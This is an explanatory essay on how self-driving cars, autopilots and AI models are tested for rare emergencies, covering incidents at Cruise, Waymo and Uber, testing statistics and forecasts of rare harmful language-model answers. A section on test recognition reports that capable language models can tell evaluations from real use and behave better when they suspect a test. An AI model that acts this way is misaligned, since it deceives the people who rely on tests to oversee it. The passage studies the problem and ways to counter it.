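A system that can't work out what to do should at least recognise that it can't. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, as when a blurred image could show either a cyclist or a pedestrian, and a system can handle it by allowing for both possibilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from meeting something that was absent from training. It is more dangerous because the right answer may not be among the possibilities the system considers.

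The simplest warning sign is low confidence in the network's own output, but this sign can be absent when the input is unfamiliar. A typical image classifier divides 100% confidence among the labels it knows. If those are "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", it has to divide the 100% among them even when the image shows a sofa floating down a flooded street, and it may well give "car" 95%.

Engineers have several better methods. They can train a few networks separately and compare their answers, which often differ on unfamiliar scenes even when they match on familiar ones. They can measure how far a network's internal activity is from anything it produced in training. They can have the system predict the next few seconds and raise an alarm if something else happens. Ordinary software can also check for conditions the system is known not to handle, such as conflicting sensor readings or rain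 that is too heavy.

A system's confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Calibration tends to fail on unfamiliar data, where it matters most. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods on data that differed more and more from the training data. Every method became less reliable as the difference grew, though groups of networks held up best. Being well calibrated on familiar data didn't guarantee that a method would stay so on the altered data.

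In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The models did this fairly well, but their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. Current models are much more capable and may be better at this too. But a model learns to judge its own reliability from examples, which is a reason to expect its judgement to be worse in situations the examples didn't cover.

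Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms if real trouble is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one scene in a million is beyond a car's ability, and that its detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags one ordinary scene in 10,000. In ten million scenes, it will catch about ten real cases and raise 1,000 false alarms. If each alarm goes to a human, that person will see a real problem about once in every 100 requests and may get used to approving them.

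### Stopping and asking for help

The standard term for the safe state that an automated car should reach is "minimal risk condition". Under the industry's definitions, a level 4 car has to reach one without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He thinks level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that waits for remote help by pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

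Stopping can cause an accident. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn in front of an oncoming car, predicted that the other car would turn, and braked in the middle of the junction. The other car went straight and hit it, injuring people in both. IEEE Spectrum also describes stopped robotaxis blocking streets and emergency vehicles. In one case, about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote operations centre and trapped a human driver among them.

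Remote staff for robotaxis may confirm the car's proposed action or suggest a route without steering it themselves. The car therefore has to detect when it needs help, describe the situation correctly, and stay safe until somebody answers.

### Cruise in October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car began to pull out of traffic, as it was programmed to do, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

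Pulling over after a scraped door makes sense because it clears the lane, but it was a terrible response with a person under the car. The fallback worked as programmed, but the software selected it based on an incorrect assessment of the situation, even though one of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. Exponent, an engineering firm that studied the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

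California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay where they were after more kinds of crashes. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal such a rare problem, but a drill with a dummy under the car might have revealed it.

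If a car has just hit something and can't identify it, moving is usually the option that could make things much worse. Designers could require stronger evidence for moving than for staying still, and have a remote worker look through the cameras before the car moves. Staying still is sometimes the wrong choice, for example on a railway crossing or next to a fire.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

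On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

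Waymo's cars could handle each junction on its own, but so many signals failing at once was new. Because the cars run the same software, they all asked for help. Waymo didn't report how many cars got stuck, so the 7,000 crossings don't give a success rate.

A simple calculation shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 staff, each of whom answers one request a minute, and that a car stands still until it gets its answer:

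| Driving time between a car's requests | Cars standing still | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | About 1% | About 1 minute |
| 1 hour | About 2% | About 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 40% | 20 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 70% | 35 minutes |

The staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. While the cars ask less often than that, hardly anyone waits. Above that rate, the queue grows until enough cars are standing still to bring the number of new requests back down to 1,200. (The figures are illustrative, and a real blackout would be worse, because stopped cars get in the way of others.)

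Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive may free a blocked car first, when they should start with the one in front of it. Smith also speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the staff's suggestions. Waymo later pointed to the backlog of requests instead, but a longer power cut could easily disconnect the cars. Smith wants companies and local officials to plan together for lost communications and overwhelmed staff.

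Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue, but the cars will also make more decisions without a human check, and some of those will be wrong. Cummings argues that the blackout shows today's robotaxis aren't truly self-driving, because remote staff watch over them. But the blackout is also a problem for her own remedy, human oversight, which is scarcest when every car needs it at once.

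### Garmin Autoland

An aircraft can't stop and wait for advice, so its fallback has to be a landing. Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first approved in 2020, can automatically land some small aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. It picks an airport based on fuel, weather, terrain and runway length, announces its plans over the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

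Garmin reported the first use of Autoland in a real emergency in December 2025. On the same day as the San Francisco blackout, a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

The automated radio message announced that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the aircraft's operator, both pilots were alert and chose to leave the system on, because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The software was therefore wrong about the crew, but this did no harm, because landing at a suitable airport was the right action either way. Symptom-based procedures at nuclear plants can likewise lead to the right action even when operators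 have misdiagnosed the cause.

Autoland responds to many different emergencies in the one way its designers prepared, by landing a working aircraft without a pilot. It doesn't reason about new situations, and it would have been useless on United 232, where the controls had failed. One landing, with two capable pilots ready to take over, is also too little evidence to judge its reliability.

### Flying with fewer pilots

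Aircraft manufacturers have proposed relying more on automation in airliners too. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board. EASA commissioned a study of both from a group led by NLR, which published its conclusions in 2025.

The study concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. The risks it identified were that a lone pilot might fall ill, fall asleep or have to leave for the toilet, and that there would be no second person to catch mistakes. EASA requires evidence that such flights would be equally safe, and the lack of that evidence doesn't prove they would be more dangerous.

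The resting pilot would be the fallback. Sleep inertia can leave a person who has just woken up slow and confused for some time. The captain of Air France 447 returned from his rest to an aircraft that was already stalling, but he had two colleagues at the controls to tell him what had happened. A pilot returning to help a lone colleague could ask only that colleague, who might be the person in trouble.

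## Testing whether a person or a machine is ready

Regulators want evidence before they let one pilot fly alone or a robotaxi carry passengers. Counting failures in trials can provide that evidence, but when failures are rare, it takes far more trials than most people would guess.

### What a clean record rules out

If a pilot mishandles a share *p* of engine fires, the chance of handling *n* independent fires in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce that perfect record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value, called the 95% upper bound, is 1 minus the *n*th root of 0.05. When *n* is about 30 or more, this is close to 3/*n*.

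| Trials without a failure | Failure rates this rules out |
|---|---|
| 4 (two years of six-monthly checks) | Above 53% |
| 60 (thirty years of six-monthly checks) | Above 4.9% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

Four passed checks therefore prove very little on their own. A pilot who would mishandle half of all engine fires has a 1 in 16 chance of handling four in a row correctly. Thirty years of passed checks would bring the bound on the pilot's failure rate down to about 5%, but skill changes over that time, so the early checks are poor evidence of current skill.

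### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

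That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even more miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven itself about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reported just over 220 million miles with no human driver through the end of March in *From the road* (2026), and 271.3 million through June 2026. At that pace, the total has probably passed 300 million by now.

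These 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for, but they don't settle how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo car, none of them apparently the car's fault. Two of these, in San Francisco and Arizona, appear to have happened within the 271 million miles. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count these deaths too. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles.

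Even then, the comparison would be rough. The national rate covers freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's figures cover only surface streets. The comparison is also biased against a small fleet, because a death in a crash between a robotaxi and a human driver is counted against only the robotaxi's miles, while a death in a crash between two human drivers is counted against both cars' miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

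### What Waymo's miles do support

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes compared with 58 expected at the human rate. If the comparison is fair, the true reduction is probably at least 85%, even allowing for luck. For crashes with any injury, the reported reduction is 82%.

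Results for single cities need more care. In three of them, Waymo had no serious crashes at all, and it lists the reduction in each as 100%:

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of having none if Waymo were no safer than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | About 10 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | About 3.6 | About 3% |
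| Atlanta | 8.6 million | About 1.9 | About 15% |

(The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's figures for its mileage and for human crash rates.) Luck could easily explain the Atlanta result, but it can't explain the Los Angeles one.

Researchers outside the company have also found a benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, compared crashes serious enough to report to the police over roughly 50 million miles. It found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars were also rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), which is some reassurance that they don't cause more of these crashes by stopping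 suddenly.

All of these miles come from cities with hardly any snow. Waymo pools them across every version of its software and hardware because splitting them would leave too few miles for each version. But the Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six this year, although changes in reporting may explain some of the drop. If the software really has improved that much, the early miles are poor evidence of how it drives now, and the next update could make its driving worse. For each new release, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument from test results that the system is safe enough.

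The total is also weak evidence about any particular rare emergency. Waymo argues that its crash rate couldn't be so low if its cars failed in many of the hard situations that people face. That is convincing for dangers the cars meet every week, such as a driver running a red light. But a danger that arises once in 100 million miles would have come up about three times, and the cars could have mishandled it every time without changing the average crash rate much. The 3/*n* rule also assumes that trials are independent, which they aren't when all the cars run the same software. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, many cars sent requests for help at the same time.

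### Why a few checks can be enough for a pilot

Regulators can license pilots after only a few checks because they rely on what instructors know about how people generalise. Someone who can handle a fire in the left engine can almost always handle one in the right, and an examiner who sees a pilot struggle with one emergency has a fair idea of which others that pilot would also handle badly.

A made-up example shows how much this knowledge adds. Suppose that 95 of every 100 candidates would each mishandle 2% of engine fires, and the other five have a serious weakness and would each mishandle half. The average failure rate is 4.4%. About 88 of the 95 good candidates would handle four test fires correctly, but only 0.3 of the five weak ones would. Among those who pass, about one in 280 is weak, and the average failure rate is 2.2%. From the four successes alone, the examiner could rule out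 only failure rates above 53%. The check works because the examiner already knew what weak candidates are like and roughly how common they are.

Even for people, this knowledge has gaps, as Casner's pilots showed when they struggled with familiar emergencies that were presented in unfamiliar ways. Hardly any of it exists for a new machine. Nobody knows what share of newly trained networks have a serious weakness, or what the weakness would look like. Stickers on a stop sign fooled one vision program, for example, and no driving examiner would think to test for that. Experience with earlier versions helps somewhat, but retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations that nobody tested. Testing a thousand identical cars doesn't solve the problem, because they all run the same network and their results don't show how the next one will perform.

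### Staging emergencies and correcting the count

Testers can stage emergencies much more often than they naturally occur and then correct the results for the higher rate, a method called importance sampling.

Let *f*(*x*) be how often situation *x* occurs in ordinary driving and *q*(*x*) how often it occurs in the test. In *n* test drives, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all the drives that ended in failure.

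If the test makes a situation 1,000 times as common as it is on the road, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure.

For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 2% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is two per million trips, so testers would need about five million ordinary trips to see ten crashes. If they instead stage a cut-in on half of 1,000 test trips, they can expect ten crashes in the 500 cut-ins. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again two per million. Testers learn about as much from these 1,000 trips as from five million ordinary ones.

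Testers can get by with fewer trips only if they stage the right situations. If the car also crashes when a mattress falls off a truck, and the test never includes one, the estimate will be too low and the testers won't be able to tell from the results. If the car instead crashes on one of the 500 uneventful trips, that crash has a weight of about two, because those trips are half as common in the test as on the road. That one crash raises the estimate from two per million to two per thousand, and the testers would have to run many more trips to find out whether it was a fluke. They also need to know *f*(*x*). If cut-ins are really twice as common as they think, the true crash rate is twice their estimate.

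Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used this method to test a real automated car on tracks in Michigan, adding simulated traffic to what its software received. The simulated drivers behaved normally most of the time, but a neural network trained on safety-critical moments from simulated driving chose when one of them should do something dangerous. The researchers weighted the results using records of ordinary driving, which showed how likely each such manoeuvre was. They estimated that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, which would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the dangers all came from other drivers, so the results can't show what the car would do on a flooded road.

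Waymo has used a simpler method, which is to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulate them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers already have. The simulations don't test for crashes that only a machine would cause, such as when Cruise's car drove off with a pedestrian underneath it.

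### Forecasting a language model's worst answer

A company may test a language model on a few thousand prompts before release, and users then send it billions. Importance sampling can help here too, but it works by causing many failures, which may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. An alternative is to measure how close the model came to failing on each test prompt and extrapolate to rarer prompts.

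This is possible because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by running the prompt many times, or calculate the chance of one particular answer directly from the model. The result is useful even if the model never gave a harmful answer during testing.

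Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If we write a probability as 10 to the power of −*k*, then *k* shrinks by about the same ratio each time the number of prompts goes up tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.01% (*k* = 4), and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.1% (*k* = 3). The ratio is three quarters, and the forecast continues from there:

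| Number of prompts | *k* | Chance that the worst prompt produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5% |

In practice, the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores on a suitable scale, which amounts to the same thing.

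They tried this on four models from Anthropic, with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used all the scores rather than just the highest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

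An estimate that is off by a factor of ten can still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk. The bigger limitation is the assumption that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test contained. If one kind of prompt is so rare that the test includes none, the highest test scores may be unrelated to the risk it poses.

That happens with real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts labeled "toxic" from real chatbot conversations and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low, even though it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

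Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can help if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a difficulty an examiner also has with a new machine. To address this, they repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small group and a large one, use the small group to forecast the worst scores in the large one, and train the model to make the forecast more accurate. To prevent training from improving the forecast by making the model more dangerous, they discard any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk.

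One test of this training used a model instructed never to reveal a password. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so a typical error became roughly eight times smaller. Training that only pushed the risk down cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. The worst-case risk fell about as much with both kinds of training. On the toxic prompts, where the aim was to change the model as little as possible, the improvement was smaller, with a median factor of 3.3.

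The training can correct the forecast only for kinds of prompt that appear in the training set. The idea is still attractive because a model that fails predictably is easier to license than one that fails slightly less often but without warning.

### When the candidate knows it is a test

All these methods assume that candidates behave in the test as they would in real use, but people often don't. A pilot revises before a check, sleeps well and expects something to go wrong, and may have heard from colleagues what it will be. Machines can have the same problem without understanding what a test is. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

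A language model can do this without being programmed to. Research from 2025 and 2026 generally finds that capable models can tell test scenarios from real use much better than chance, and stronger models tend to be better at it. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks staged, and they tend to behave better when they do. In some experiments, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test and the models then behaved somewhat worse, which suggests that recognition is part of the reason for the good behaviour. The size of the effect varies a lot between models and tests, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

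Running more tests doesn't solve the problem of a model recognising them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails the ones it recognises. Only the other 10% are informative, so 3,000 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 300, and they rule out failure rates above 1% instead of 0.1%. Testers can't correct for this unless they know the 90% figure. Importance sampling and tail forecasts would also underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about ten or more, even with correct arithmetic.

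A model's ability to recognize tests probably matters most in rare emergencies, because they look like tests. A message saying that a reactor is losing coolant and that only the model can act is much more likely to be a researcher's test than a real report. A model that has learned this could behave well in every drill, then mistake a real emergency for another drill, which might make it careless about the consequences.

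Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building scenarios from recordings of real use, including the dull parts. They can also check whether the model's behaviour changes when they remove obvious signs of a test. Another option is to run a new system alongside the current one on real inputs and record what it would have done, without letting it act. Airlines already get something similar from flight recorders, which capture how pilots fly when no examiner is watching. These methods don't capture many real emergencies, but they do show whether a person or a model behaves the same way in ordinary work as in the test.

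## How preparing machines differs from preparing people

An AI system doesn't panic during a drill or forget it months later, but it lacks much of what a new recruit knows on the first day. Some of these differences matter less in a rare emergency than they seem to.

### Copying a lesson to the whole fleet

Waymo uses its cars' rare collisions to improve the software that every car in its fleet runs. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argues that Waymo's driving can therefore keep getting better, while human driving as a whole is "essentially stagnant".

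The fastest example came on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flood on a 40 mph road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that every affected car had an interim update by the end of that day. According to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where the cars could operate and changed their maps. These changes didn't teach the cars to handle floods. An airline can similarly restrict its operations overnight by cancelling flights.

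Changing how the cars drive took Waymo much longer:

| Problem | First incident Waymo identified | All cars had the update | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | The same day (restrictions only) | Waymo still had to develop the full remedy |
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing came after the update |
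| Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Eleven more cars did it between 1 October and 9 November |

Waymo's school-bus fault shows how copying software can spread an error. The company's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains that the software then sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions.

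Human drivers pass school buses too, but they don't all start doing it in the same month. Suppose that 1,000 human drivers meet the same unusual hazard on one day and each has an independent 1% chance of mishandling it. About ten will do so, and the chance of more than 20 is less than 1 in 500. Now suppose that 1,000 identical cars meet it, and there is a 1% chance that their software can't cope. The expected number of failures is still ten, but it comes from a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. A city's ambulances can deal with ten crashes. (Real cars would fall somewhere in between, because no two of them see exactly the same scene.)

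Shared errors also make a second copy of a model nearly useless as a check. If two pilots each miss a warning 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. Two copies of one model looking at the same data may both miss it 10% of the time.

The best objection is that people's errors aren't independent either. A whole generation of airline pilots practised the same flawed stall drill, and it took years to retrain them. A shared fault in software is at least easier to find. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after one incident, it inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the self-driving fleet was covering about two million miles a week. Nobody could infer from one person's offence that other drivers had probably done the same.

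Waymo limits the danger by releasing most updates in stages. The school-bus fix took 12 days to reach every car. This gives engineers time to notice a new fault while few cars have it, but the remaining cars keep the old fault in the meantime. A sensible compromise is to send out restrictions at once and release changes in driving behaviour gradually. Even restrictions can fail. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three cars entered closed freeway lanes on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from such closures.

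### The amount of practice

Under ICAO's model programmes, an airline pilot spends about 16 hours a year in a simulator, or 480 hours over a thirty-year career. Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven about 20 billion miles in simulation. At 30 miles per hour, that is roughly 670 million hours, more than a million times the pilot's career total.

The fleet also has more real collisions and near-collisions to learn from than any one person. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, cite an estimate of one police-reported collision per half a million miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 42 years. Waymo recorded 47 contacts between its cars and other road users or objects over 6.1 million miles in 2019, although 29 of these happened only in simulation and many were minor.

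The machine's advantage is smaller than it looks from these totals. Pilots spend most of their 16 hours dealing with things going wrong, while most simulated miles may be uneventful. People also need far fewer examples. The pilots in the Delft experiment flew differently after half an hour of unpredictable practice, whereas OpenAI's robot hand needed about 100 years of simulated practice to learn to turn a block.

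People can also allow for a simulator's flaws. If an instructor tells a midwife that the doll is stiffer than a real baby, she will adjust. A driving network gets no such warning, and a billion more miles in the same simulator won't correct what it learned from the simulator's mistakes.

Pilots have limited time to train, so ICAO lets airlines group malfunctions and practise one from each group. A developer can train a machine on every malfunction in thousands of variations, so the effort should go into finding the situations and checking that the simulator reproduces them accurately. A company that wants to show how well it has prepared its cars should report how many distinct emergencies they practised and how it validated the simulations, because the number of miles is a poor measure of preparation.

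### What people know before they start

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. By 17, a person has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours. In that time they have learned that heavy things are hard to stop, that children run after balls, and that people in uniform expect to be obeyed, so driving lessons only need to add the controls and the traffic rules.

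A Waymo recall in November 2026 involved a car that had followed a police officer's hand signals at a junction and had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would know that the officer was still there. Driving lessons don't teach this, because babies come to understand in their first year that hidden objects still exist. The car's software may have lacked this knowledge, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* doesn't give the cause in any more detail, so it may have failed in some other way.

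Models trained on large amounts of text and video have acquired much of this knowledge. Waymo's burning-vehicle example and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that these models have closed much of the gap in recognising and describing odd situations.

The gap seems wider when a system has to act on what it recognises. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars in the flood recall could fail to stop even after detecting that a lane might be impassable. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in language models. Video may also be a limited substitute for experience, because it shows only what happened after the choice a driver made. By acting, a learner can try different choices and see what follows each, as a toddler does with a cup at the edge of a table.

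Human background knowledge shouldn't be overrated. Twenty hours of practice can be enough to get a driving licence, but it doesn't make someone a safe driver. American teenagers have about three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Everyday experience can also mislead people in an emergency, as when a pilot feels the aircraft sinking and wrongly pulls the nose up.

Training for people can leave out what everybody knows, but training for machines can't. Driving examiners don't check whether a candidate would drive off with a pedestrian under the car. Somebody has to think of testing a robotaxi for that, and test designers may find it hard to imagine not knowing something so basic.

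### Reaction times without adrenaline

Unlike a human driver, a self-driving car has no adrenaline and never looks away from the road. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing a street near her school in Santa Monica, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She had come out from between vehicles and reported minor injuries. Waymo claims in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

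The human in this comparison is a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It measures response time from the moment the evidence first contradicts what a driver would have expected, such as when a foot appears beyond a bumper. The predicted response time rises in a straight line with the time the evidence takes to become unmistakable. Waymo fitted this line to real drivers who had their eyes on the road. After the predicted response time, the model brakes or steers. Waymo also uses the model as a pass mark in staged conflicts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that engineers can shift this line up or down to make the model respond more slowly or more quickly.

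Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, compared its software with this model in 16 conflicts from the company's simulations of the fatal Chandler crashes:

| | Waymo's software | Attentive human model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes out of 16 is small, but the software also had the lower injury risk in every conflict. The comparison favors people in one respect, since no real driver is always attentive.

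The comparison is unfair to human drivers in another way. The model gives the imaginary human the same speed and position as the software at the start of the conflict, so it measures only how well each driver responds once a conflict has begun. In Santa Monica, the imaginary human was driving past a school at 17 mph because the Waymo car was. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* objects that a person would know to expect children there and might have slowed down.

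A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Braking equally hard over a given distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed. The car slowed from 17 mph (289 when squared) to about 6 mph (36), a drop of 253. The same braking from 16 mph (256) would have almost stopped the car by the time it reached her. The model's slower human, who hit her at 14 mph, would have stopped before reaching her if they had started at about 10 mph. This ignores where the child would have been by then, but it suggests that a little caution beforehand could have helped as much as a very fast reaction.

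Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. It is based on active inference, a theory in which a driver keeps predicting what will happen and chooses actions that should lead to expected and preferred outcomes. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026) reports that the model closely reproduced when people responded in two driving-simulator studies, which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out. That makes it a more realistic benchmark than a simple reaction time. But four of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the company partly funded Delft's work, as the preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses. An outside body should probably choose the imaginary driver if regulators are to rely on it.

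Machines don't startle, but they can have something like surprise. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes that a car could calculate, while driving, how far another driver's behaviour differs from what its software predicted. Whether the car then responds well depends on what the software does when its prediction fails.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of how she had been moving, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. When it finally identified the danger, it delayed braking for another second because its designers had wanted to avoid needless emergency stops. The software felt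 no fear, but it still lost several seconds to an event that didn't fit its categories, much as a surprised pilot does.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Stressed people can also fix on one danger and miss a worse one.

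A machine therefore doesn't need the "calm down" step of a technique like COOL. It may still need an equivalent of "observe", which for the Uber car would have meant tracking an object's path even as its label kept changing.

### Forgetting all at once

Unlike a pilot, a neural network doesn't lose skills through disuse. But developers have to retrain it as the world changes, and retraining can erase an old ability within hours.

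Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network's abilities share the same parameters. In a toy network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, suppose the old skill works when *a* + *b* = 2, and the network has learned *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The new skill works when *a* = 3. If the network is then trained only on examples of the new skill, *a* rises to 3 and *b* stays at 1. The sum is now 4, so the old skill is lost. Setting *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would allow both skills, but training on the new examples doesn't move *b* towards −1 because the new skill doesn't depend on *b*.

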